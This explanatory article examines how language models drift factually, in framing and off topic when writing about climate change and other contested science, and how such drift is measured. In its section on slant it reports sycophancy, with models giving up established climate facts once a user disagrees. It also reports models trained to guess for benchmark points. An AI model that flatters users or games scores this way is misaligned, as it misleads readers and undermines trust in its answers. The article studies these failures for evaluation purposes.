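# How reliably language models write accurate, on-topic text about climate change and other contested science

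## How language models write about disputed science, and three ways they drift

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to explain, draft, rewrite and summarise text on climate change, vaccines, nuclear power and other contested science. "Contested" here means disputed in public or in politics, whether or not scientists still dispute it. The generated text is nearly always fluent, but it can be wrong, slanted or about something other than what the user asked. "Drift" means any departure from the facts, framing or subject that the text should have kept to.

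### How a model produces a paragraph

Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which becomes six tokens, three of them for "preposterous". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which generally contains between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. The program picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random, weighted by the probabilities. With random draws, the same request may produce a different paragraph each time.

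No step in this loop checks a statement against the world. If "hotter" is a likely word after "warming makes heatwaves", that is because of the text the model learned from. Many current products add a web search or some reasoning before the answer. Both can help, but the model still generates the answer token by token.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and developers adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good responses to instructions and then, commonly, on human preferences. In this last step, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and developers adjust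 the language model until its answers earn higher predicted scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It trains the model to write answers that people prefer, which are not always true.

When someone uses a language model, it receives instructions from the user prompt, which the person types, and the system prompt, a standing instruction usually written by whoever built the application. The user may never see the system prompt. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They put "Tell me a bio of" and a person's name in the user prompt and set the length of the answer in the system prompt. A newspaper could likewise put its house style on climate in the system prompt. Both prompts become part of the text that precedes the answer, so a careless line in either can skew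 the answer.

### One request, three failures

Suppose someone asks a model for a paragraph on whether warming makes heatwaves worse. It does. Heatwaves have become more frequent and more intense over most land since the 1950s, mainly because of human greenhouse gas emissions. The three bad answers below are invented.

Factual drift occurs when a model writes something that the evidence contradicts, such as "Heatwaves have become rarer over most of the world's land since 1950, because warming mainly affects the winter." It also includes claims that no evidence supports, such as a precise death toll credited to a study that does not exist, even if the number happens to be close to the truth.

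Framing drift covers problems with stance, emphasis, certainty and tone. For example, a model might write, "Heatwaves have become more frequent in many places. Warming may have played some part in this." Neither sentence is false, but the second conveys far less certainty than the evidence warrants. A paragraph that demands a ban on coal when the user asked for a neutral explanation is also framing drift, as is false balance, in which a text presents a well-supported finding and a poorly supported rival as equals.

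A user asked about the effect of warming, and the model answered, "Heatwaves are dangerous for older people. Close the blinds by day, drink water often and check on neighbours who live alone." This advice is sound, but it is topic drift because it doesn't describe the effect of warming.

A single text can drift in all three ways at once, but distinguishing them is useful because a check for one can miss the others. For example, a reader who checked every sentence of the second and third answers for false statements would find none.

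### Whose dispute it is

Judging whether a text is too cautious or too confident requires knowing how strong the evidence is, and public argument is a poor guide to that. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but they disagree about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will cause and how rainfall will change in particular regions. Public argument is often about the part that scientists regard as settled. In a survey experiment across several countries, *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* reports an average agreement of 4.5 with true climate statements and 3.3 with false ones. People could tell the two apart on average, but the gap of 1.2 is smaller than the standard deviation of answers to the false statements, which was about 1.5.

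Some disputes are about values rather than evidence. Whether a country should build nuclear power stations depends partly on what its people think is fair or worth the risk, so research can inform the choice but can't settle it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of why models agree with their users, uses a grading scheme that separates these disputes from factual ones. A claim counts as "contested" only where there is substantive evidence or expert disagreement on both sides. A claim that the evidence refutes is "invalid", however many people believe it. Claims that rest on faith or values get their own label, so graders don't have to mark them true or false.

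The assessment reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are a standard reference on what scientists agree about climate change. The IPCC, a United Nations body that dates from 1988, convenes large numbers of scientists to read and assess published research, but does no research of its own. Its latest complete report, the Sixth Assessment Report, came out between 2021 and 2023. It has volumes on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, as well as a synthesis. Each volume has a summary for policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line. The scientists state how sure they are of a finding in calibrated language, a set of fixed terms such as "high confidence". The reports take years to write, so they lag behind the newest research.

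### Where false statements come from

Bad training text is the obvious source. Climate myths are all over the web, and a model that learns from the web learns the myths along with the refutations. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that pretraining would produce errors even if every document were true. Their argument goes by way of an easier task. Take a mixture of valid and false statements, half of each, and use the model to sort them. A model that cannot sort them cannot reliably avoid writing the false ones:

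err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the model's rate of false output, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements that it sorts wrongly. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which is small after pretraining. For example, if the training text never mentions a person, their birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so both subtracted terms are close to zero. The model sorts these dates no better than chance, which puts err_iiv near one half, so it gets nearly every such birthday wrong if it answers at all. In a related result, Kalai and colleagues expect that if a fifth of all birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining will invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

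This suggests that models are more likely to make errors about climate details that few documents mention. Many documents explain that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but the death toll of one regional heatwave, or the exact title of a paper about it, may appear in one document or none. An older example fits this pattern. In tests from late 2023, reported in *Common errors in Generative AI systems used for knowledge extraction*, Havlik and Pias (2024) asked ChatGPT for scientific references on the environmental impact of language models. One reference was real, but the link given for another, "The Carbon Footprint of AI: A Major Problem", led to a paper on dark matter. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, and this example doesn't show how often current models make such errors.

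Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but it does so only in part. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right can then expect a tenth of a point from guessing and zero from "I don't know", so tuning for a higher score encourages guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong. The bound on pretraining errors does not apply directly to a finished product, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which post-training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Famous climate myths are therefore probably a smaller worry than obscure details.

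Longer texts are slightly less accurate. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 94.5 percent of the individual facts in GPT-4o's biographies were correct when the model wrote 100 words, and 90.5 percent when it wrote 500. For descriptions of things other than people, the figure fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent. To test whether early mistakes lead to later ones, the researchers planted a false first sentence and had the model continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. Accuracy rose by two to three percentage points when they asked for 400 words on two parts of a person's life instead of one. The model seems to have run out of facts it could produce reliably and filled the space with less reliable ones.

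*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports a different result from tests of more than 50 models. Early errors did lead to later ones, and length added a further, limited loss of accuracy. The tasks were in logic, mathematics, code and similar fields, where one line often depends on the line before. In a biography, by contrast, a wrong birth date doesn't make the other facts wrong. Explanatory prose about heatwaves is probably closer to the biography, but a passage that reasons from one figure to the next may not be.

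### Where slant and digression come from

Preference training is the usual suspected cause of framing drift, through sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. If the people who compare answers prefer those that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly and the language model learns to agree. A user who asks about heatwaves and mentions in passing that the subject is overblown may then get a softer answer than one who does not.

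The evidence that raters prefer agreement is weaker than this explanation requires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded responses from three large collections of human choices. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but the margin was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common result in all three. The preference was often largest where the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, agreeable answers to invalid moral or interpersonal claims had a margin of 23.4 points. So some preference data could teach a model to flatter, but raters do not seem to reward flattery in general. Whatever the cause, models do give in to users. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports a UNESCO and University College London test in which the best models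 often abandoned established climate facts once a user disagreed.

Raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and a reward model learns this preference too. This can lead a language model to overstate a tentative finding, the opposite of what happens when it weakens a firm finding to please a doubter.

Emphasis can shift without any pressure from the user. *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Schäfer, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Sommer and von Querfurth of climate stories written by language models. The stories agreed with the scientific consensus, but they neglected climate justice and people's vulnerability to climate impacts, and they tended to follow one plot of hope and redemption.

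Topic drift sometimes happens simply because the instruction left too much open. "Worse" could mean hotter, longer, more frequent or deadlier, and the user may have had one country in mind. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) lists 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and tests how models behave when prompts omit some of them. Models often met the missing requirements anyway, but inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to degrade when developers updated the model. Putting every requirement into one prompt did not solve the problem, because performance fell when the instructions grew long and complex.

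Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users’ Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT’s Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, had 937 US adults question ChatGPT in November 2024 on subjects that included climate change and vaccines. In the 747 conversations they could analyse, only 19.1 percent of users tried any of eight prompting strategies, such as setting a length, giving context or asking for references.

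A language model can also fail to answer a clear request because it lacks the source material. Havlik and Pias asked ChatGPT to list all the indicators mentioned in the latest IPCC reports. It replied that it had no access to them and offered to help with generic performance indicators instead. The reply was honest about the missing access but didn't answer the question.

### What readers go by

Drift matters more if readers don't notice it, and an experiment in *PLOS Climate* gives some reason to doubt that they reliably do. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate climate-related claims and asked them how credible they found the claims and ChatGPT's responses. Wang then analysed the conversation logs for six features of the responses: valence (roughly, how positive the wording is), formality, bias, recency, authority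 cues and semantic richness.

The credibility ratings depended mainly on differences between readers. People who accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger gave higher ratings. With these differences accounted for, positive wording and semantic richness were still associated with higher credibility, and authority cues were associated with slightly less extreme climate attitudes.

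Accuracy is not among the six features, so a highly rated answer may still have been wrong. The correlations also don't show that positive wording caused anyone to trust an answer. Participants in the study by Xue and colleagues viewed answers in more complex language less favourably, yet those answers produced more positive attitudes on the issue, so how much readers like a text is not a reliable measure of its influence either. Schäfer and colleagues cite work by Bulian and others in which AI answers to climate questions often did better on clarity, style and tone than on accuracy, completeness and the treatment of uncertainty, so an editor who approves a generated paragraph because it reads well may miss errors and omissions.

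## Deciding what the text should say

Before prompting a model, a writer should list the claims the text will make and decide how firmly to state each one. The writer can then check the draft against this list.

Statements fall into three groups. A settled finding is a factual claim with evidence so strong that experts in the field no longer dispute it. The text should state it flatly, without qualifiers such as "many scientists believe". An uncertain finding is also a factual claim, but researchers know the answer only roughly or still disagree about it. The text should give the best estimate, the range around it and the date of the source. A value question depends on what people want or think is fair. The text should set out the relevant facts, attribute each position to the people who hold it and leave the verdict to the reader, unless it is openly advocacy.

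An argument is about values if no further evidence could settle it. For other arguments, the latest major assessment of the research usually shows whether the evidence has already settled them.

Many sentences mix the groups and need splitting first. "Nuclear power is too dangerous and too slow to help the climate" contains a claim about accident rates, a forecast of construction times and a judgement about acceptable risk. Two labels from Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grading scheme help with awkward cases. A "partially valid" claim contains some truth but omits an important qualification, so the text should add the qualification. An "unsupported" claim is factual but lacks adequate evidence, so the text should leave it out or say that the evidence is missing. Having two people sort the list separately also helps. When three of these researchers labelled 299 exchanges to check their automatic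 grader, they worked alone first and then discussed their disagreements.

### The IPCC's scales

The IPCC has already sorted many climate findings by confidence. Al Khourdajie (2025) explains in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* that IPCC authors follow a guidance note on uncertainty when they decide together how confident they are in a finding. The resulting calibrated language has two scales.

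The confidence scale has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. Authors choose a level by considering how much good evidence there is (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high). The IPCC's 2007 report attached numbers to the levels, such as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct for "high confidence", but the guidance dropped these in 2010. A model may still repeat them from older pages.

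The likelihood scale does have numbers. Authors normally use it only where they have enough confidence to estimate a probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
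| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A finding described as "likely" has up to one chance in three of being wrong, which is probably more than most readers assume. "Low confidence in a trend" means that the evidence is thin or conflicting, but it is easy to misread as meaning that there is no trend. Authors may state the most strongly supported findings as facts, without using either scale.

A writer should copy the IPCC's confidence term along with the finding rather than ask a model to choose one. Al Khourdajie wrote in 2025 that AI literature tools could not judge the quality of studies or weigh conflicting results, both of which are needed to choose the term. Even if newer models can do this, "high confidence" in an IPCC report records the judgement of a particular group of experts, and a model's own estimate does not. Paraphrasing is also a risk. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025),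 in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AI intermediaries could dilute the IPCC's carefully chosen wording.

### Ten statements, sorted

The table sorts eight common statements about climate and energy and two from other fields. The IPCC figures come from its Sixth Assessment Report.

| Statement | Group | What the text can say |
|---|---|---|
| People are warming the planet | Settled | Human activity has warmed the air, the oceans and the land. |
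| Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3°C | Uncertain | The best estimate is 3°C. The likely range is 2.5 to 4°C, and the very likely range is 2 to 5°C. |
| Climate change caused this storm | Uncertain | Warming made the storm's rain heavier, by the amount that a named study estimates. |
| Hurricanes are becoming more common | Uncertain | The share that reach Category 3 or above has likely grown over four decades. There is low confidence in any long-term trend in the total number. |
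| The world will pass 1.5°C of warming | Uncertain | It very probably will, though later cuts in emissions could help to bring the temperature back down. |
| Carbon dioxide is good for crops | Settled, but incomplete | It helps many crops to grow, but it also changes the climate in ways that harm them. |
| Without new policies, the world will warm by more than 4°C by 2100 | Uncertain, and out of date | The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C. |
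| Countries should build more nuclear plants | Value question | The text gives emissions, costs, building times and safety records, and says who favours building and why. |
| Vaccines cause autism | Settled, and false | Large studies have found no link. |
| Genetically modified crops are unsafe to eat | Settled, and false for crops now on sale | They carry no greater known health risk than conventional crops. |

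The storm statement needs rewording before anyone can sort it. A storm has many causes, so attribution scientists estimate how much stronger or more probable warming made it by comparing the present climate with an estimate of the climate without human warming. After Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017, Geert Jan van Oldenborgh and colleagues estimated that warming had made the rainfall about 15 percent heavier, with a range of 8 to 19 percent. If no such study exists yet for last week's storm, the text can give only the general finding, in which the IPCC has high confidence, that warming makes the rain from such storms heavier.

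Text about the 1.5°C threshold risks sounding fatalistic. Al-Monitor (2025) interviewed the chair of the IPCC, who had called crossing it "almost inevitable". The chair described the steps that would bring warming back to 1.5°C, including very significant cuts in emissions. A text that reports only the "almost inevitable" part leaves out these steps.

The crop statement shows how a true claim can mislead. In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a report that discussed the benefits of carbon dioxide for plants, written by five scientists who dispute much of the mainstream assessment. In Carbon Brief's *DOE factcheck*, one reviewer replied that scientists widely acknowledge these benefits, but objected that the report left out the net effect, which many studies find to be negative even for the United States. The report's figures for the direct benefit were also more than twice those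 in the best literature.

The 4°C statement assumes RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions. For years, many studies and news stories treated it as the path the world was on. Liberty Nation, a conservative outlet, reports that the IPCC now calls such projections implausible. The view has changed, but the judgement appears to come from researchers who design scenarios for climate models, not from the IPCC itself. Language models are trained on far more text from before this change than after it, so a writer should check any claim about the "business as usual" future against a recent source.

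Official sources are sometimes unreliable. A 2019 Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no higher risk of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Yet in November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its web page to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, although no new study had overturned the existing evidence. A model told to follow the agency's website would have given a different answer after the edit.

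The accuracy of a claim about the safety of genetically modified crops depends on which crops it covers. The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that the crops then on the market were riskier to health than conventional ones. That finding doesn't show that all future modified crops will be as safe, and it doesn't settle whether shops should label such food, which is a question of values.

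### Too much doubt and too little

False balance makes a claim seem more doubtful than the evidence warrants, as in "Some scientists blame people for the warming, while others point to the sun." Text can also overstate certainty. "Doubling carbon dioxide will warm the planet by exactly 3°C" does this by leaving out the uncertainty in the estimate, and "Science says that we must build nuclear plants" does it by presenting a value judgement as a finding.

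AI systems have both downplayed and exaggerated climate change. xAI's chatbot Grok framed it as a matter of "perspective" and often cited discredited views alongside mainstream science, according to The Daily Climate's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot downplays climate risks, boosting fringe views*. Grok's developers said they had adjusted it to seem more politically neutral. In *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, Tamang (2025) used statements about climate impacts from the IPCC's 2023 synthesis and found that models frequently overestimated the impacts compared with the IPCC's experts. The models exaggerated more when they had to answer as a climate scientist.

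In both cases, an instruction that sounds like a fix made the problem worse. Asking for neutrality can produce false balance on settled findings, and asking for scientific authority can overstate uncertain ones. This is the main reason to set a rule for each statement instead of one tone for the whole text. The same paragraph can consistently state the human cause of warming bluntly and claims about hurricane numbers tentatively.

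In a subtler case, the Energy Department's report states that the world's climate models offer little guidance on how the climate responds to extra carbon dioxide, a claim that Carbon Brief marks as false. The models do disagree, by several degrees at the extremes. But the IPCC's narrower range also draws on observed warming and evidence from ancient climates. A writer who quotes only the spread of the models therefore exaggerates the uncertainty, even though the numbers are right.

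### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. Both documents have rules for disputed subjects that are similar to the three-way sorting.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes an objective point of view the default. The model should describe significant views fairly but give each one attention in proportion to its support, which rules out false balance. The document also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. Needless hedging about a settled finding is therefore a fault, though a smaller one than being wrong.

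The model should not steer users towards an agenda of its own either. In March 2026 OpenAI said, as part of its reasoning, that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The most relevant change since then came on 18 August 2026, when OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The question "Why did global warming stop?" has such a premise.

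*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's current text, dates from January 2026 and compares the model's position to that of a judge or civil servant who serves people with very different politics. By default, Claude should use neutral terms, offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions and keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself. This reticence is mainly for questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people will not welcome it. The document explicitly rejects false balance. Claude should also be willing to disagree with experts, so the document does not simply equate truth with official consensus.

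That exception matters because Anthropic's shorter statements omit it. Fortune (2025) reported on a company post about "political even-handedness", under which Claude should treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. Anthropic repeated the principle ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections and said that it rewards Claude in training for responses that reflect the values the company wants. Applying equal depth to the claim that people are not warming the planet would create false balance, so the rule works only after someone has decided that a question is political rather than factual.

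Neither company gives its model a public list of settled findings, so the model has to decide case by case which findings are settled. The rules are also mostly defaults. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's summary of an early 2025 version of OpenAI's document, lists the objective point of view as a user-level rule, which a user or the developer of an application can override. A campaign group can therefore ask for a one-sided leaflet and get one. The documents describe what the companies want and don't show how often the models comply.

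### What the US government asks for

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, and does not regulate what companies offer the public. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

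In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order. Agencies must put the principles into their contracts, and they had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. They must also obtain basic documents from vendors, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, along with a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Also in March, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause that includes the principles.

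The order does not mention climate change. But the administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from the government's main guide to managing AI risks.

A model's plain statement that humans are causing warming complies with the order as written, because it truthfully answers a factual question. An IPCC author could also accept the order's wording on uncertainty. But the order doesn't settle who decides whether a disputed statement is fact or dogma. A company that wants federal contracts has some reason to soften anything an official might dislike, although there is no direct evidence here that any company has done so with its climate answers. The Daily Climate reports that the administration has begun using Grok in federal data analysis.

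### Who sets the answer key

Anyone who tests a model's accuracy needs a list of answers that count as correct. On climate, that list usually comes from the IPCC or bodies that rely on it, and sceptics object that this builds a political view into the test.

Critics made this case again in November 2026, after UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published its test of how readily models drop climate facts, or "cave", as the headline of Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) put it. Worrall (2026), in *United Nations Complains AI Models are Not Adhering to their Climate Brainwashing*, described what the models had dropped as indoctrination. Pirate's Cove's *UN Has Hissy Fit Over AI Giving Wrongthink Answers On Climate Doom* (2026) quotes a Breitbart article that describes the same behaviour as retreating from "the climate movement's policy preferences".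 In response to UNESCO's recommendation that AI systems people use for important climate information be independently evaluated, William Teach, who runs the blog, wrote, "By independent they mean their own cult officers."

Haugen (2024) gives a longer version of the argument on the blog of Judith Curry, who wrote the Energy Department's report with four others. Haugen writes that language models are meant to match established facts, but that most of these facts rest on consensus, which can be wrong. In Haugen's view, the climate consensus reflects institutional bias, political agendas and money rather than an impartial review of the evidence, yet search engines and AI tools default to NASA, the IPCC and the United Nations. Haugen argues that an AI that always promotes one perspective stifles dissent and strengthens the people already in power.

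Nalven (2026), in *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change*, tried to show that the models' default position is only one option. Nalven gave alternative sources to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.0 and a ChatGPT model based on GPT-5.2, and all three moved to what Nalven calls climate realism. In *Climate Misinformation from the United Nations*, Pielke makes a narrower complaint, accusing the IPCC of having falsified a graph on disasters and climate more than 15 years ago, and climate scientists of ignoring obvious lapses in integrity.

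Although a consensus can be wrong, the case for human-caused warming doesn't depend on trusting the IPCC. Separate groups have measured the warming with thermometers, satellites and ocean floats, and laboratory physics explains why carbon dioxide traps heat. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, which scientists expect from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. Someone who rejects the answer key on this point needs another explanation that fits all of these observations, and questioning the motives of the people who wrote the key doesn't provide one.

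The IPCC also faces competing political pressures. The governments that approve its summaries include major oil exporters, which have strong reasons to resist alarming language. Nalven's experiment shows that models write from the sources they receive. It can't show which sources are right, because a user who gave the models exaggerated climate claims might well shift their text in the opposite direction.

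This reply doesn't answer the whole objection. Buck and colleagues, who are not sceptics, write that the IPCC "is not a purely scientific organization". Its job includes building a consensus that governments accept as legitimate. It is neutral on policy in principle, but it has symbolic power to make some courses of action look legitimate. They also worry that AI could close off policy options by presenting a single "correct" synthesis. Al Khourdajie adds that the number of studies the IPCC cited equalled 60 percent of the indexed climate literature for its first report and about 15 percent for its sixth. Stricter selection may explain part of the fall, but the reports could still miss important findings.

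These points matter little for settled findings, which don't depend on a few missing studies or on how a summary phrases them. They matter more for uncertain findings, where the choice of studies, scenarios and headline numbers can change the impression a text gives. For example, RCP8.5 was long used as the expected future, though critics including Pielke had objected to this for years. For uncertain findings, a fair answer key should therefore accept any answer within the published range, give its date and follow the IPCC's full chapters where the summary is vague. The next assessment is not due until 2028 or 2029, so some entries will need newer sources.

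The objection is right about value questions. Teach supposes, for the sake of argument, that people have caused most of the warming, and then asks why the remedies are so often taxes, fees and limits on personal choice. Readers can't learn from IPCC findings how much freedom or money to give up for a cooler planet, and an answer key that marked one reply as correct would be political. But the UNESCO example in the Breitbart article is about whether a carbon tax would reduce projected warming. That is a question about effects, and someone who opposes the tax can still answer yes.

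UNESCO's proposed evaluations would cover "policy reasoning", which could mean questions about what a policy does or about which policy is best. Evaluators could address much of Teach's suspicion by publishing every question with its accepted answers and sources. Sceptics could then see whether a model had lost marks for getting an effect wrong or for preferring the wrong policy.

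## Measuring accuracy, framing and relevance

An answer key defines what counts as correct. To measure how often a model's answers differ from the key, a tester must also choose questions, score the answers, check that the scorers are reliable, and read enough answers to rule out chance.

### Choosing the questions

Developers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, March 2026) compared one climate benchmark, ClimaQA, with questions people actually ask. ClimaQA contains about 3,000 questions that language models generated from textbooks. The roughly 6,000 real questions came from a climate chatbot for the French public and from two public collections of conversations with general-purpose models.

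A language model labelled each question by topic, the user's purpose and the form of answer needed. The benchmark and the real users' questions differed on all three. Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of the real questions. Climate policy and the energy transition, which users often asked about, hardly appeared in the benchmark. About 60 percent of the benchmark questions were fact lookups, roughly 40 percentage points more than among users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or practical writing such as an email or report. The benchmark also called for single values, brief statements or multiple-choice answers, while users mostly needed paragraphs and lists. The gaps in purpose and form remained when the researchers looked only at questions on atmospheric science.

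A model could fill in missing words correctly and still write a slanted paragraph in reply to an open question. One ClimaQA item, for example, asks for the missing word in a sentence about organic compounds in the air, whereas one user of the French chatbot asked whether nuclear energy can be sustainable when its waste is so hard to manage.

The study covers only one family of benchmarks, and people who share their conversations may not be typical users. But the three sets of real questions covered very similar topics despite coming from different places. Liu and colleagues found that the topics of the IPCC's latest reports match users' interests well, except for public awareness and communication, which the reports cover thinly. They suggest drawing test questions in the same proportions as users ask them. An organisation that logs its own requests has an even better source of such questions.

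### Eight things to rate

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) presents a detailed way to score answers about climate. The study used 300 questions: 100 popular Google searches, 100 climate myths rephrased as questions and 100 that GPT-4 generated from Wikipedia. Seven models answered each question in three or four sentences.

Raters scored the answers on eight dimensions. Four are presentational: style, clarity, correct language and tone. The other four, accuracy, specificity, completeness and uncertainty, are epistemological, meaning they concern how well the answer represents scientific knowledge. For each dimension, raters rated their agreement with a statement such as "The answer is accurate" from 1 to 5. Raters who gave a 1 or 2 also had to select the problem from a list. The lists contain 30 issues in all, including "biased",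 "vague" and "takes scientific findings out of context".

This scheme covers all three kinds of drift. Accuracy concerns factual drift, tone and uncertainty concern framing drift, and specificity and completeness concern topic drift.

The 32 raters all had at least an undergraduate degree in a field related to climate. Each completed a tutorial and then passed a test that involved finding the flaws in three answers. Three raters scored each answer.

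Even qualified raters miss problems, so the researchers gave them AI assistance. GPT-4 picked out one to three key statements from an answer, named a relevant Wikipedia article and selected the paragraphs most relevant to each statement. It then wrote a short critique of the answer on each dimension, quoting the paragraphs for the epistemological dimensions. To test whether this helped, the researchers wrote 30 answers with one known issue each. A majority of the three raters found 18 of the issues (60 percent) without assistance and 23 (77 percent) with it. The difference is only five answers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but raters also reported more issues in the main study when they had assistance.

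The table shows average scores from September and October 2023 for three of the seven models. These models are obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest.

| Dimension | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Falcon-180B | GPT-4, raters without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.54 | 4.35 | 4.36 | 4.45 |
| Clarity | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.39 | 4.57 |
| Correct language | 4.58 | 4.38 | 4.41 | 4.74 |
| Tone | 3.06 | 3.26 | 3.37 | 4.35 |
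| Accuracy | 3.48 | 3.67 | 3.81 | 4.49 |
| Specificity | 2.71 | 3.13 | 3.15 | 4.41 |
| Completeness | 2.26 | 2.61 | 2.73 | 4.32 |
| Uncertainty | 2.05 | 2.21 | 2.55 | 3.38 |

The first three columns show the gap that Bulian and colleagues reported between fluent writing and weaker science, but the last column makes that gap harder to interpret. GPT-4 scored 4.32 for completeness from raters who worked alone and 2.61 from raters who read critiques. Part of the drop must come from real omissions that the critiques pointed out. But GPT-4 also wrote the critiques, and its prompt told it to disagree that the answer was good unless it fully agreed. The researchers acknowledge that a mistaken critique could convince a rater. Scores from this framework are therefore comparable only between tests that used the same procedure.

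The low uncertainty scores also need careful interpretation, because a third of the questions were about myths, and the right reply to a myth is often a settled finding that needs no hedge. Raters chose "uncertainty missing" in 77 percent of their ratings of GPT-4 and "incorrect" in only 4 percent. Tone scores have a similar problem. An answer about volcanoes scored 2.0 for tone, with "biased" among the issues, because it added that human activity drives climate change. That sentence was irrelevant to the question, but it was not biased. A tester can avoid such confusion by telling raters whether each question concerns a settled finding, an uncertain finding or a matter of values.

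### Checking one claim at a time

A score of 3 for accuracy doesn't show which statement is wrong. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a finer measure, which splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each of them against a chosen source:

score = supported facts ÷ all facts in the text

The invented sentence "Heatwaves have become more frequent since the 1950s, mainly because the sun is brighter" scores one half because it makes a true claim about heatwaves and a false one about their cause.

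*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind this measure: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. All three are harder to meet in contested science. The false cause in the example is much worse than a wrong decade would be, but both would lower the score equally. An IPCC chapter and a newer study may also give different ranges for the same quantity. A tester should therefore mark the errors that would each make a text unacceptable, and date the sources in the answer key.

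The measure also rewards brevity. A model that writes one safe sentence can score 100 percent, and *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) notes that a model could raise its accuracy by repeating a single correct fact. Later methods try to fix this and other weaknesses. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore's fact extraction works only for biographies, while a successor, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and considers the surrounding sentences. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes another successor, SAFE, which runs web searches for each fact. Newer versions mainly speed up the process.

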